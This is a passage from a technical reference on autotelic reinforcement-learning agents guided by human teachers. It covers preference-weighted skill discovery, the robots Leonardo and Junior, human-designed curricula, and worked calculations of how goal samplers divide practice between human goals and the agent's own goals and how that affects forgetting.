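This $\alpha$, a different quantity from HuGE's, sets how much weight the agent gives the teacher's preferences relative to variety. The researchers mostly used 0.2, and also trained a version that takes $\alpha$ as an input, so the user can choose the balance after training. That version worked for values between those used in training, but not outside that range.

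In a later test, a controller combined the learned skills to reach random points in the room. It received no information about the hazards:

| Skills learned with | Targets reached | Average hazard cost |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity reward only | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| Diversity and preferences together | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| Preferences first, then diversity | 68.9% | 3.9 |

Adding preferences almost halved the cost and barely lowered the success rate. The agent that put preferences first was safer but explored too little of the room to reach many of the targets.

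To get these results, the teacher compared 1,280 pairs by default in this simple room and 2,800 in the harder robot simulations. With only 40 comparisons, the skills were no better aligned with the teacher's preferences than those of the agent without a teacher. HuGE could work with little feedback because its policy didn't depend on the answers, whereas here the reward depends directly on the estimated preferences, so a poor estimate distorts it.

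The teacher was again a program, with one partial exception. The three researchers spent an hour making 1,400 comparisons and trained a model on them, which then answered the agent's questions. The results were similar to those with the exact formula, with some noise that the researchers attribute to the indirect procedure. They were about the easiest teachers an agent could have, because they had designed the task and could look at drawn paths.

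### Asking a different question

Comparisons are hard to make when a person wants several kinds of behaviour. Someone training a robot footballer to run and to kick can't sensibly say whether a good run beats a good kick, so each comparison has to specify which kind of behaviour it is about. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) show that the chance of such a question being informative about a relevant kind falls as the number of kinds grows. They instead ask the teacher to name the behaviour or call it irrelevant, and these answers don't become less useful as kinds are added.

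Their agent learns to predict the labels and earns reward for behaviour that fits one of the named kinds. It reserves an equal share of its skills for each kind, so that the easy kinds don't take up most of them. In the experiments, a program supplied the labels, and the number of relevant kinds was fixed from the start. The agent can find new ways to run or kick, but a third useful kind of behaviour that the teacher hadn't thought of counts as irrelevant.

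Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLIE*, try to get more out of each answer. The teacher labels short stretches of behaviour as bad, neutral or good. The agent already has a map of its states, learned without labels, on which states a few steps apart lie close together. To judge a new state, it measures the distance on this map to the nearest bad, neutral and good examples, $d_0$, $d_1$ and $d_2$, and computes a weight between 0 and 2:

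$$w = \frac{e^{-d_1} + 2e^{-d_2}}{e^{-d_0} + e^{-d_1} + e^{-d_2}}$$

The weight multiplies the diversity reward. A state at distances 3, 2 and 1 gets a weight of about 1.6, and one at distances 1, 2 and 3 gets about 0.4, so the same movement gets nearly four times the reward near the good example. The method doesn't train a separate model of the teacher's preferences, which removes one way that having few labels could mislead the agent. To spread the labels out, the agent asks about behaviour that differs most from what the teacher has already seen.

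Luan and colleagues prove that the resulting classification makes at most about twice as many errors as the best possible one. The proof assumes an unlimited supply of labels, so it offers little assurance about the sparse feedback the method is meant for. The method also assumes that neighbouring states are about equally desirable, which is doubtful at the edge of a staircase. In the experiments, each task had marked good, neutral and bad regions, so a program probably gave the labels.

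Yang and Moerland (2025), in *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, replace the human judge with a foundation model, a large model pre-trained on general data. It scores each state according to a person's intentions, and the scores weight the diversity reward. Their simulated cheetah learned to stop flipping and rolling. Human patience no longer limits the number of judgements, but a model that scores a certain kind of state wrongly will probably do so every time. HuGE's noise tests left out this kind of consistent error, which here enters the reward directly.

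## Teacher and agent choosing tasks together

In a mixed-initiative curriculum, teacher and agent decide together from moment to moment what the agent tries next. The robot Leonardo at the MIT Media Laboratory learned this way from human teachers. By contrast, the people who guided HuGE compared states it had already reached and could not tell it what to try next.

An earlier experiment with a computer game suggested that people want this kind of say. In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz (2006) had players use rewards and punishments to train Sophie, a simulated agent learning to bake a cake. Players could also attach a reward to an object. Such a reward makes sense as feedback only if Sophie has just used the object, but 15 of 18 players rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. Thomaz interpreted these rewards as hints about what Sophie should do next. When she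 gave players a separate way to send such hints, Sophie learned better.

### How Leonardo decides what to do

*Robot Learning via Socially Guided Exploration* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2007) describes the learning system of Leonardo, a robot that can see objects, faces and pointing hands and understands a limited set of spoken phrases. Leonardo plays with toy boxes that have buttons, switches, levers, lights and a lid.

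Leonardo starts with no goals and makes them from changes it observes. If a box at a certain spot goes from off to on, the new goal is for a box of that type at that spot to be on. The robot learns a separate policy for each goal, whereas later agents use one goal-conditioned policy. It gives itself a reward of 1 whenever the goal holds. Thomaz and Breazeal call a goal together with its policy a task. The robot updates all its tasks after every action, so it can learn about other goals while attempting one, much as in hindsight relabelling.

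When the goals of two tasks differ in at most four features, the robot tries to merge them into a task that ignores the differences. For example, if it has learned to switch on red buttons in two different places, the merged task is to switch on a red button anywhere.

Two numbers between 0 and 1, called drives, influence what the robot does next. The novelty drive reflects how unfamiliar recent events are. After each change the robot observes, the drive rises for a time

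$$t = \frac{30 \text{ seconds}}{\text{number of times the robot has seen this change}}$$

so it rises for 30 seconds after a completely new change, but for only 3 seconds when the robot sees the same change for the tenth time. Otherwise it slowly falls. The mastery drive is the average success rate of the tasks the robot could start from its current state. If it has opened the lid in 3 of 4 attempts and turned the light green in 1 of 2, mastery is (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63.

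Three behaviours compete for control of the robot, and the drives and the teacher both affect which one wins:

| Behaviour | What the robot does | Its own reasons | What the teacher can say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Makes a new task from the latest change, unless it already has one with that goal | The novelty drive has risen sharply | "Look Leo, it's ...", with a name for the state |
| Mastery | Picks a known task at random from those it can start here, and practises it | The mastery drive is low | Nothing |
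| Explore | Tries the action the teacher suggested, or picks one itself | The novelty drive is low or the mastery drive is high | "Leo, try to ...", with an action and an object |

A suggestion makes the Explore behaviour more likely, but the robot may still practise a known task or make a goal out of something that has just happened. Naming a state likewise makes the robot more likely to turn that state into a task, which then carries the teacher's name for it. Naming is a form of goal injection, whereas a suggested action leads to a new goal only if it produces something the robot hasn't seen.

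Sigaud and colleagues wanted agents that could weigh a suggestion against their own goals. The robot Leonardo had done a simple version of this 14 years earlier, but it could not judge whether a suggestion was any good. A pointless suggestion raised its odds of exploring as much as a useful one did, and the rest depended on its own drives.

The mastery drive also differs from learning progress. If the robot always fails at a task, the average stays low and further practice remains likely, whereas a sampler based on learning progress would switch to other tasks.

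The teacher can't see the drives, so the robot's face shows what it is doing. It raises its eyebrows and ears and opens its mouth when creating a task, and lowers its eyebrows and ears when practising one. Afterwards it looks happy if the attempt succeeded and sad if it failed. Each expression lasts two or three seconds. After carrying out a suggestion, the robot looks at the teacher to acknowledge the suggestion and invite a comment. It nods when the teacher names a state, makes a confused gesture when it hasn't understood, and glances at the teacher more often when it is unsure of a task.

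Signals like these can change how people teach. In one version of the cake game, Sophie looked at objects before choosing one. Compared with players whose Sophie didn't look around, players of this version gave less guidance when Sophie had few options and more when it had many.

### Leonardo with and without a teacher

Thomaz and Breazeal first compared one session alone with one session with a human teacher. The robot had a box whose button switched a light between green and red, and whose lid opened only when the light was green. In about 50 actions alone, the robot learned tasks for all four states of the box (open, closed, green and red), but it didn't merge any, so each task worked only in the situation where the robot had learned it. With the teacher, it created six tasks. Five came from actions the teacher had suggested, and the teacher had named four of the six states. The teacher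 also moved the box around, which taught the robot that making the light red and opening the lid don't depend on where the box is.

Thomaz and Cakmak's *Social Learning Mechanisms for Robots* summarises a larger experiment that followed. Nine people without expertise in robot learning each taught Leonardo about a more complicated box. They knew how the box worked and had to make sure the robot learned to turn the light blue, open the lid and play a song. They could suggest actions, name states, and test whether the robot had learned what they named. The researchers compared the results with those of the robot learning alone. The averages and the degrees of freedom in the tests imply 12 solo runs.

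They tested 12 differences and found six significant ones. The last column gives the one-tailed p-value that follows from each t-statistic:

| Measure | Alone | With a teacher | t(19) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions before reaching any of the three goals | 11.2 | 3.56 | 2.11 | 0.024 |
| Tasks learned in total | 10.4 | 7.55 | 7.18 | < 0.0001 |
| Tasks related to the blue light | 0.83 | 1.33 | −2.58 | 0.009 |
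| Tasks related to the open lid | 1.00 | 1.77 | −1.83 | 0.041 |
| Start states, out of five, from which the robot could later open the lid | 0.58 | 1.56 | −2.88 | 0.005 |
| Actions needed later to turn the light blue | 2.66 | 1.69 | 2.19 | 0.021 |

With 12 independent tests, about half of such experiments would produce at least one "significant" result by chance. The strict Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by 12, giving 0.0042. Only the total number of tasks meets that threshold, and the lid result just misses it. A more lenient correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among significant results, keeps the total, the lid result and the number of tasks related to the blue light. The printed significance levels only make sense for one-tailed tests. With two-tailed tests, only the total would remain significant, whichever correction is used. Still, six significant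 results out of 12 are far more than chance would usually produce, so the teachers very probably made a difference, even if most of the individual effects are uncertain.

The most reliable effect is that the robot learned fewer tasks with a teacher, though Thomaz and Cakmak don't give the length of the sessions, and shorter sessions with teachers would also have this effect. On average, tasks related to the blue light or the open lid made up at most 41% of what it learned with a teacher and at most 18% of what it learned alone. *Learning from human teachers with Socially Guided Exploration* (Breazeal and Thomaz, 2008) describes the taught sets of tasks as more focused and efficient, and those from self-exploration as broader.

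This teaching narrows what the agent practises, whereas the help in Help Me Explore widened what the agent could do. The difference probably comes from how much there is to do in each environment. A robot alone with one toy box discovers most of what can be done with it, so a teacher mainly decides which parts it practises, but five blocks allow far more than an agent finds alone.

The results were also modest in absolute terms, as even the taught robots could open the lid from fewer than a third of the start states on average. The teachers' instructions included the song, which required the most complex sequence of actions, but none of the teachers focused on it. The experiment therefore provides no evidence on whether people can help a robot with a goal that is hard for it.

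### What people choose to show a robot

Thomaz and Cakmak studied teachers' choices more closely with Junior, a humanoid upper body about ten inches tall. Junior doesn't set its own goals. It can poke or grasp whatever object a person puts in front of it, and it learns to predict the result. In *Learning about Objects with Human Teachers*, they compared 14 people from their campus with a systematic procedure that tried five objects in every position and orientation on a grid, 756 trials in all.

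The people favored some objects and configurations over others. They started with objects that are easy to grasp, and 86% of the people first placed an object where Junior could reach it. They stayed with one object at a time, usually until Junior did something with it. Most said they had no strategy, but all of them said yes when the researchers asked whether they had presented the same object several times. They also gave more examples of objects with more possible effects. Of the box's nine configurations, they mostly used those in which something could happen.

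As a result, rare effects, such as a ball rolling or a lid coming off, made up about twice as large a share of the people's trials as of the systematic ones. Junior can open the box in only one orientation and a narrow range of positions. People who noticed this moved the box in tiny steps within that range and tried few positions outside it. One person discovered that Junior would pick up a ball in front of the bottom half of the box and drop it in. The researchers estimate that a systematic search over pairs of objects would need about 67,000 trials and produce this effect in only five.

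People also missed some of Junior's abilities. Four of the 14 never noticed that its poke could tip some objects over, so they never gave an example of that. Most didn't realise that Junior could grasp objects very close to its body, because they placed objects at a distance that looked comfortable.

Both patterns affected what Junior learned. The researchers trained classifiers to predict each effect. Those trained on the people's examples were better at predicting rolling and opening, and about as good at predicting lifting and moving. A classifier trained on one person's examples usually did worse than one trained on everybody's, so a single session with one teacher wasn't enough. A robot like Junior can find effects its teacher hasn't noticed only by exploring without a teacher.

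Half of the people worked with a version of Junior that looked up at them when it couldn't centre an object in its view. Everyone in this group noticed, and they generally moved the object in response, although none could say exactly what the problem was. In the other group, two people stopped and asked the experimenter for help because nothing was happening. The evidence that looking up made people faster is weaker. People took 11.7 seconds to fix a problem when Junior looked at them and 13.6 seconds when it didn't, which isn't a significant difference. It became significant when the researchers left out one slow participant, who accounted for about 23 of the 97 problems they analysed.

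### Designing a curriculum

Leonardo's teachers chose one action at a time. Other researchers have asked people to plan a whole sequence of tasks, or to adjust the difficulty as training goes on. The experimenters in these studies set the task the agents must learn, so the agents aren't autotelic, but the studies show how people order an agent's practice.

Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2018), in *Curriculum Design for Machine Learners in Sequential Decision Tasks*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to design a curriculum for a virtual dog. The dog had to learn to carry out the command "move the bag to the yellow room" in a house with five rooms and three objects. Workers could choose practice tasks from a library of 16 simpler houses, each with a list of commands, for a total of 94 possible tasks, none of which used the final command. A program,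 not the workers, then trained the dog on the chosen sequence with rewards and punishments.

Each participant watched the dog train on a first version of their curriculum and had to revise it at least once. The researchers excluded 15 of the 95 participants, mostly for finishing suspiciously fast, which left 160 curricula with an average of 3.4 tasks. The dog needed less feedback to learn the final task after a human-designed curriculum than when it started from scratch. When the training program made no mistakes, the dog needed less feedback for the curriculum and the final task together than for the final task alone.

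Part of this benefit may owe little to the participants' judgement. Peng and colleagues also generated 800 random curricula, and these reduced the feedback needed for the final task too. Most practice tasks share words with the final command, so almost any practice gives the dog a head start. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), a survey of the field, reports that people did choose better than randomly in one respect, as they tended to pick practice tasks involving the concepts in the final command, such as "bag" or "yellow". Curricula with more of these tasks worked better. According to the survey, very little research has looked at how people design curricula.

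People also tend to start with easy cases, as Junior's teachers did. Peng and colleagues describe an experiment by Khan et al. in which people taught a robot which objects it could grasp with one hand, beginning with extreme examples and gradually moving towards borderline ones.

In *Human Decision Makings on Curriculum Reinforcement Learning with Difficulty Adjustment*, Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2022) let a person check how the agent was doing ten times in each training run and make the task easier, make it harder or leave it alone. One agent had to find its way past obstacles on a grid, another had to get over a wall, and a four-legged one had to crawl to a moving target.

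The wall shows why a person might do better than a fixed schedule. The agent can jump over a low wall, but to get over a high one it must first push a block into place and climb on it. An automatic curriculum that raised the wall at regular intervals kept it low for the first 3 million of 5 million training steps. By then the agent had become so used to jumping that it never learned to use the block, and it did worse on the highest wall than an agent trained on that wall from the start.

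Zeng and colleagues show two runs with human guidance on the wall task. One clearly beat training from scratch and the other ended at about the same level, but both did much better than the automatic curriculum. On the grid, agents with human guidance learned to handle five obstacles, while those trained from scratch failed with more than three. The crawling agent also did better with guidance. The researchers acknowledge that they had few users, and the difference between the two wall runs shows how much the result can depend on the person.

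Neither study shows that people order tasks better than a good automatic method. Peng and colleagues compared their participants' curricula with direct training, and Zeng's users beat an automatic curriculum that ignores how well the agent is doing. A sampler based on learning progress would have responded to the agent's results, but it might have wrongly moved away from the high wall whenever progress there stalled.

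Ten choices determined the conditions for up to 10 million training steps. Because a person had set the difficulty of every episode, the human share of practice was effectively 100%, and this took far less work than suggesting a goal in each episode. A person could also set a range of difficulty and let an autotelic agent pick its own goals within it, but neither study tried that.

### A checklist for teachable agents

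Sigaud and colleagues used research on how adults teach children to list 19 properties that a teachable autotelic agent and its tutor should have. They then scored three systems on these properties: IMAGINE, DECSTR, and GANGSTR trained with Help Me Explore (HME). The tutor was a program in all three.

| Property | Meaning | IMAGINE | DECSTR | GANGSTR + HME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learner* | | | | |
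| Autotelic learning | Sets its own goals and judges its own success | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open-ended learning | Keeps taking on harder problems | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Few-shot learning | Uses old skills to learn new tasks in a few tries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hierarchical learning | Builds complex skills out of simple ones | No | No | Yes |
| Sensitivity to social signals | Responds to the tutor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
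| Proficient language learning | Learns to understand and use rich language | Partly | Partly | No |
| Recognition of pedagogical signals | Notices that someone is teaching, for example from their gaze | No | No | No |
| Observational learning | Learns by watching people who aren't teaching | No | No | No |
| Modelling the tutor | Infers what the tutor expects | No | No | Yes |
| Internalisation | Later gives itself the guidance it got from the tutor | No | No | Yes |
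| Pragmatic learning | Considers why the tutor chose a particular signal | No | No | No |
| *Tutor* | | | | |
| Motivation regulation | Keeps the learner interested in the goal | No | No | Yes |
| Managing the zone of proximal development | Offers goals just beyond what the learner can do alone | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Pedagogical demonstrations | Demonstrates in a way that makes the point clear | No | No | No |
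| Modelling the learner | Keeps track of what the learner can do | No | No | Yes |
| *Their exchange* | | | | |
| Social tutoring | The tutor instructs or gives feedback | Partly | No | Partly |
| Task-based tutoring | The tutor performs the task | No | No | No |
| Social transparency | The learner asks questions or shows what it has understood | No | No | No |
| Task-based transparency | The learner's attempts show what it can do | Yes | No | Yes |

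GANGSTR with Help Me Explore meets 11 of the 19, while IMAGINE meets five and DECSTR four. Three of GANGSTR's 11 describe the tutor, which is a program, so they would depend on the teacher if a person replaced it. Junior's teachers adjusted the difficulty without being asked, by starting with easy objects. But they didn't know everything Junior could do, and Leonardo's teachers avoided the hardest goal.

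GANGSTR is marked as having internalisation because it uses rehearsal. This is a rather literal reading of Vygotsky's concept. He used it to describe how children turn adults' guidance into speech to themselves and eventually into thought.

All three systems lack the same six properties, most of which concern understanding a teacher's intentions. Sigaud and colleagues cite a study of 30 children building with blocks, none of whom copied the tutor's movements blindly. The tutor often demonstrated an improved version of what the child had just tried, and the child copied that. An agent that stores such a demonstration as its own experience misses the tutor's intention. Agents in another family infer what a teacher believes and wants. They have all six properties but generally can't keep learning new skills on their own.

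Other systems meet some of these six items as the table defines them. The fishing robot learned from recorded human demonstrations, which is task-based tutoring. Leonardo's nods, glances and confused gestures count as social transparency, though Sigaud and colleagues didn't include Leonardo in their comparison.

Thomaz and Cakmak also tested a robot that learned by watching another robot play. It had to learn which combinations of object and action make a sound. When only a few objects made sounds, it learned well by favouring the objects its playmate had used, and copying the playmate's movements worked poorly. When only a few actions made sounds, copying movements worked better. Copying both the object and the action worked well in either case. If the playmate was often doing something else, it helped to copy only what had produced a sound. The researchers had chosen this robot's single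 aim, so it wasn't autotelic either.

The agent in Akakzia's 2022 thesis comes closer to filling one of the gaps because it requests help when its progress slows, and asking questions is part of social transparency. But its request doesn't tell the partner which goals it is struggling with. The partner program could use its own records to work that out, but a person would need the agent to tell them, or at least show them, as Leonardo did when it glanced up during a task it was unsure of.

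## How much practice a few human goals receive, and how that changes over time

However a person adds a goal to an agent's repertoire, the goal sampler determines how often the agent practises it. A few human goals can take up much of the agent's practice at first and almost none later, because the agent keeps discovering goals of its own.

The calculations below are this reference's own and use round numbers. They assume an agent that runs for 100,000 episodes, starting with 10 goals from a person and 90 of its own. It discovers a new goal every 10 episodes, so it ends with 10,100 goals.

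### Uniform sampling

With $k$ human goals and $n$ of the agent's own, the human share of practice under a uniform sampler is

$$\text{human share} = \frac{k}{k+n}$$

At the start, the person's goals receive 10/100, or 10%, of the practice. After 100,000 episodes, they receive 10/10,100, or about 0.1%. Their share falls because the agent now has about a hundred times as many goals, not because anyone decided that the person's goals matter less.

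Adding up the share over all $T$ episodes gives the total practice on human goals. If the agent starts with $N_0$ goals and discovers a new one every $d$ episodes, the total is approximately

$$k\,d\,\ln\left(1 + \frac{T}{d\,N_0}\right)$$

Here the total is 10 × 10 × ln(101), or about 460 episodes, which is 46 per human goal. Because the total grows logarithmically, a run ten times as long would add just 230 more. For comparison, the kitchen agent in the earlier experiments had at least 26,700 episodes for 14 goals, or about 1,900 each.

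Half of the 460 episodes spent on human goals fall within the first 9,000 episodes of the run, when the agent has the fewest skills and is least likely to succeed at hard goals. Adding the goals later doesn't help either, because the same ten goals get only about 68 episodes if the person waits until episode 50,000.

To hold the share at 10%, the person would have to add a goal every 90 episodes, or about 1,100 over the run.

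The share of practice that human goals receive falls faster when the agent finds new goals faster. In a small environment such as DECSTR's, which has 35 arrangements, the agent soon runs out of new goals and the share stops falling. By contrast, the kitchen agent whose partner named everything collected about four goals per episode. At that rate, ten human goals would get about 16 of 13,000 episodes.

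### A reserved quota

Designers can prevent this by reserving a fixed share of practice for human goals. A 5% quota gives them 5,000 of 100,000 episodes, or 500 each, however many goals the agent discovers. For the first 1,000 episodes, the uniform sampler gives human goals a larger share of practice than the quota does, but after about 2,500 episodes, their total practice is higher under the quota.

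A quota reserves episodes for the person's goals as a group, so if the person adds 100 goals instead of 10, each goal gets 50 episodes instead of 500. The agent also keeps practicing goals it has mastered unless the designers remove them from the quota. Rehearsal in Help Me Explore avoids this because the agent stores only the suggestions it has failed.

Engineers use the same idea to keep agents from forgetting earlier training tasks. In *CTSAC* (2025), a robot learns to navigate a series of increasingly difficult environments. It moves on when its success rate passes a threshold, but still revisits earlier environments at intervals. The robot isn't autotelic, because engineers chose its environments, but an autotelic agent could revisit a person's goals in the same way.

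### Sampling by learning progress

A sampler based on learning progress usually combines two rules. Most of the time it picks goals in proportion to how much the agent's success rate on them has changed, and otherwise it picks at random. Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, used this formula:

$$p(g) = \varepsilon\,\frac{1}{N} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{|LP_g|}{\sum_{h} |LP_h|}$$

Here $N$ is the number of options, $LP_g$ is the learning progress on option $g$, and $\varepsilon$ is the probability of choosing at random. They set $\varepsilon$ to 0.4. In MAGELLAN, Gaven and colleagues lowered $\varepsilon$ from 1 to 0.2 during training, so their agent began with purely random choices.

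Take $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and the agent's first 100 goals. Suppose its success rate has recently risen by 0.2 on two of the ten human goals and by 0.1 on 18 of its own, and has not changed on the rest. The human goals then account for 0.4 of a total progress of 2.2, or 18.2%. The calculation is

$$0.2 \times \frac{10}{100} + 0.8 \times \frac{0.4}{2.2} \approx 0.165$$

so the human share is 16.5%, compared with 10% under uniform sampling. The practice is very uneven, though. In 1,000 episodes, each of the two improving human goals gets about 75 and each of the other eight gets 2.

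Once the agent has mastered the two goals, their progress is zero and the ten human goals get only the 2% of practice that comes from the random part. That share shrinks as the repertoire grows, because the random part samples uniformly from all goals. At 10,100 goals, it is 0.02%.

The table compares the three samplers over the whole run. For learning progress, it assumes that the agent takes 10,000 episodes to master the two improving human goals, that the other eight human goals never start to improve, and that 18 of the agent's own goals keep improving throughout.

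| Sampler | Human share at the start | Human share at the end | Episodes on human goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10% | 0.1% | About 460 |
| Quota of 5% | 5% | 5% | 5,000 |
| Learning progress | 16.5% | 0.02% | About 1,550 |

The low share at the end is consistent with the learning-progress sampler working as intended, because it gave two goals the practice they needed and then shifted practice elsewhere. The other eight got about nine episodes each in the whole run. If they were too hard at first, the agent has had almost no chance to detect that it could now learn them.

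A goal the person adds later also starts with no record of progress, so the agent picks it only at random until something changes. With 1,100 goals in the repertoire, the agent would attempt the new goal about once in 5,500 episodes.

Samplers that favour goals of middling difficulty can also guarantee mastered goals some practice. For their best kitchen agent, Teodorescu and colleagues gave each goal a weight of 1.2 at a success rate of 50%, falling to no less than 0.2 for very easy or very hard goals. A mastered human goal therefore keeps at least a sixth of the weight of a goal with a 50% success rate. (The printed formula lacks a minus sign, presumably a misprint, and would favour the easiest and hardest goals.) This minimum also applies to each goal separately, so it doesn't stop human goals' share of practice from shrinking as the repertoire grows.

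### Rare goals in a large repertoire

Some goals in MAGELLAN's experiments were about as rare as the ten human goals are at the end of the worked example, though no person supplied them. The environment, Little-Zoo, is a text-based world in which an agent built on a small language model grasps objects and grows plants and animals. Of its 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible, and about 25 (0.1%) involved growing carnivores, the hardest achievable kind. Under uniform sampling, these 25 goals together would get about 500 of the 500,000 training episodes.

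MAGELLAN uses the language model to predict the agent's success rate on every goal, including goals it hasn't tried, and compares the current prediction with an earlier one. Practice on one goal can therefore change the estimate for similar goals. Averaged over eight runs, MAGELLAN reached a success rate of at least 90% in every category. Neither uniform sampling nor a learning-progress sampler that kept a separate record for each goal did so.

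One method that learned even faster used the same kind of rule to choose among five groups of goals that the researchers had defined, one of which contained all the impossible goals, and then picked a goal within the group. Gaven and colleagues attribute its advantage to the rule's random choices. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, choosing at random among five groups gives the carnivore goals 4% of all practice, while choosing at random among 25,000 individual goals gives them 0.02%.

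The same method would work for human goals. If the sampler first chose between human goals and the agent's own, and made 20% of those choices at random, human goals would get at least 10% of practice however many goals the agent had. Learning progress could raise that share.

Gaven and colleagues also tested what happens when new goals arrive partway through training. Every 50,000 episodes they replaced all the goals with unseen ones of the same kinds, then trained for another 50,000 with each sampler. They discuss two of these tests in detail. In the test that began after 150,000 episodes, the agent was improving on carnivores, and MAGELLAN treated the new carnivore goals as similar to the old ones and kept selecting them. It did better than the other samplers without predefined groups and about as well as the one with them. In the test that began after 50,000 episodes, the agent wasn't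 improving on anything, so MAGELLAN had no progress to generalise from, and the sampler with predefined groups found promising goals sooner.

This suggests that the best time to give such an agent a goal is while it is making progress on something similar. A goal unlike anything it is currently learning would depend on random sampling for practice, as it would with a simpler sampler. MAGELLAN's predictions were also least reliable for the hardest goals. Its predicted success rates were off by an average of 0.30 on unseen carnivore goals, compared with 0.01 for grasping.

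### Forgetting

An agent can lose a skill it stops practising, because a goal-conditioned policy is usually a single neural network, and training it on one goal changes weights it uses for others. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting.

A toy model shows how forgetting depends on practice. Suppose the policy has a single adjustable number $\theta$. The policy does best on the human goal at $\theta = 0$ and on the agent's own goals at $\theta = 1$, and its error on each is the squared distance from the best value. If a fraction $p$ of the training updates serves the human goal, $\theta$ settles at $1 - p$, and the error on the human goal is $(1-p)^2$. That error is 0.25 when half the updates serve the human goal, 0.81 when 10% do, and 0.96 when 2% do, compared with 1 if the agent never trains on that goal.

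Real networks have far more weights, so they can often find settings that suit many goals at once. Practising one goal helps another when both have the same best setting, and the two conflict when their best settings differ. *Towards Eliminating Catastrophic Forgetting in the Curriculum Learning of Math Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about sequences of maths problems. Its analysis suggests that penalising changes to the network's weights reduces forgetting in a curriculum but cannot eliminate it.

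The fraction $p$ counts training updates, not episodes. An agent that rarely practises a goal can still train on old attempts from its memory, and dividing replay equally among goals helps while there are few of them. With 10,100 goals, however, the ten human ones would get only 0.1% of both replay and practice. Memory is also limited. In Akakzia and colleagues' five-block experiments, each of the 24 parallel copies of the agent could store a million entries. If an entry is a single step, as is usual, that is about 25,000 episodes of 40 steps, after which new attempts start to replace the oldest ones.

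### How CURIOUS returns to goals it is forgetting

The CURIOUS agent uses learning progress partly to detect forgetting. It controls a simulated robot arm that can move two cubes, and it has four kinds of goal, called modules: reaching a point with the gripper, pushing a cube to a place on the table, moving a cube to a point on the table or in the air, and stacking one cube on the other. The sampler uses the formula above to pick a module, then picks a random target within it. Engineers defined the modules, but nobody teaches the agent.

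In 10% of episodes, the agent tests itself on a random module without the random variation it normally adds to its movements. Its competence on a module is its success rate over the last 300 tests, and its learning progress is the difference between that rate and the rate over the 300 tests before those. As in most such samplers, the agent practices a module as much after a fall in competence as after an equal rise.

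The agent also uses the sampling probabilities to divide its replay among modules. If the probabilities for three modules are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, 60% of each training batch comes from episodes relevant to the first module, such as those in which that module's cube moved. A module the agent is forgetting therefore gets more practice and more training on old attempts.

In one run reported by Colas and colleagues, the success rate on moving a cube to a point fell around episode 80,000 for no obvious reason, although the agent had already mastered the task. Learning progress on that module rose in response, and the agent became more likely to choose it. The run illustrates the mechanism, but without a comparison it doesn't show that the agent recovered faster than it would have under a uniform sampler.

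The researchers couldn't trigger forgetting at will, so they ran a controlled experiment with a faulty sensor. The agent first learned four modules, including one for pushing the second cube. At episode 237,500, they permanently shifted its perception of that cube by 0.05 units, which is also the margin within which a push counts as successful. The average success rate fell by about a quarter because one of the four modules was affected.

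After a sensor fault, CURIOUS regained 95% of its earlier performance in an average of 43,000 episodes, while the same agent with a uniform sampler took 78,000. Each average comes from ten runs, and the difference was highly significant. The fault required the agent to learn a new relation between what it sees and what it should do, whereas an agent that has forgotten needs to recover an old one. But in both cases the success rate falls, and the sampler responds to that fall whatever its cause.

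The recovery was slower than the increase in practice might suggest. If the pushing module was the only one with measurable progress, CURIOUS could have given it up to about 65% of episodes, compared with 25% under uniform sampling. One reason may be that the agent takes time to detect changes in a module's progress. With four modules, it tests each one in 2.5% of episodes, so the last 300 tests of a module cover about 12,000 episodes. Colas and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of progress reacts slowly.

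This delay would be much longer for individual human goals. An agent that kept a separate record for each of 100 goals would take 300,000 episodes to test each one 300 times. To shorten the delay, it would have to group the goals, test each one less, or predict its success rate from similar goals, as MAGELLAN does. Colas and colleagues report that CURIOUS worked with at least ten achievable modules in quick tests, but they expect it to fail with many more.

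They also compared a single network for all modules with a separate network for each. The agent with the single network learned the achievable goals in about 250,000 episodes, while the agent with separate networks needed about 450,000. They suggest the single network was faster because similar modules can share what they learn, but a single network is also more prone to forgetting. Keeping human goals in a separate network would protect them from interference, but the agent would probably need more practice to learn them.

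In another experiment, the advantage of CURIOUS over uniform sampling grew as the researchers added up to seven modules about cubes that the arm couldn't reach. With seven, a uniform sampler spends only 4/11 of its practice, or 36%, on modules the agent can learn. The CURIOUS agent made no progress on the unreachable cubes, so it practiced those modules mostly when it was choosing at random.

### Three ways a human goal can have a lasting effect

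Suppose a person teaches the kitchen agent to fill a cup with water and then leaves. Long afterwards, the agent might still be able to fill the cup when asked, or it might still choose to fill cups when practising alone. Or it might be making steam, which it would not have discovered without first learning to get water.

These effects can occur separately. An agent that samples by learning progress may keep a skill for a long time but rarely choose to practise it. An agent with a quota may go on practising a human goal that it never learns. An agent that has forgotten one way to fill a cup may still use what it discovered with the water.

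The human share of practice counts practice on the person's own goals but not on the further goals those goals made possible. In the worked example, suppose one in five of the goals the agent discovers depends on something the person taught it. By the end of the run, 2,000 of its 10,100 goals would have come from the person's ten, and a uniform sampler would spend nearly 20% of practice on those 2,000. The ten goals themselves would get only 0.1%, even though the person's influence had grown during the run.

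The effect of human help is difficult to measure because an agent that makes steam after a person helps it learn about water might have found water by itself a little later. The only way to tell is to compare it with agents that never had that help.

Luck can have a similar effect. In five runs of CURIOUS, the agent always learned to reach first and to push second, but the order in which it learned to move a cube to a point and to stack cubes varied. Colas and colleagues explain that a few early successes on one module raise its learning progress, so the agent practises it more and succeeds more often. A person who helped with one of these two modules at the right moment could probably produce the same effect, but if the agent would have learned both anyway, the help would only change the order.

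### Lessons from agents that store advice

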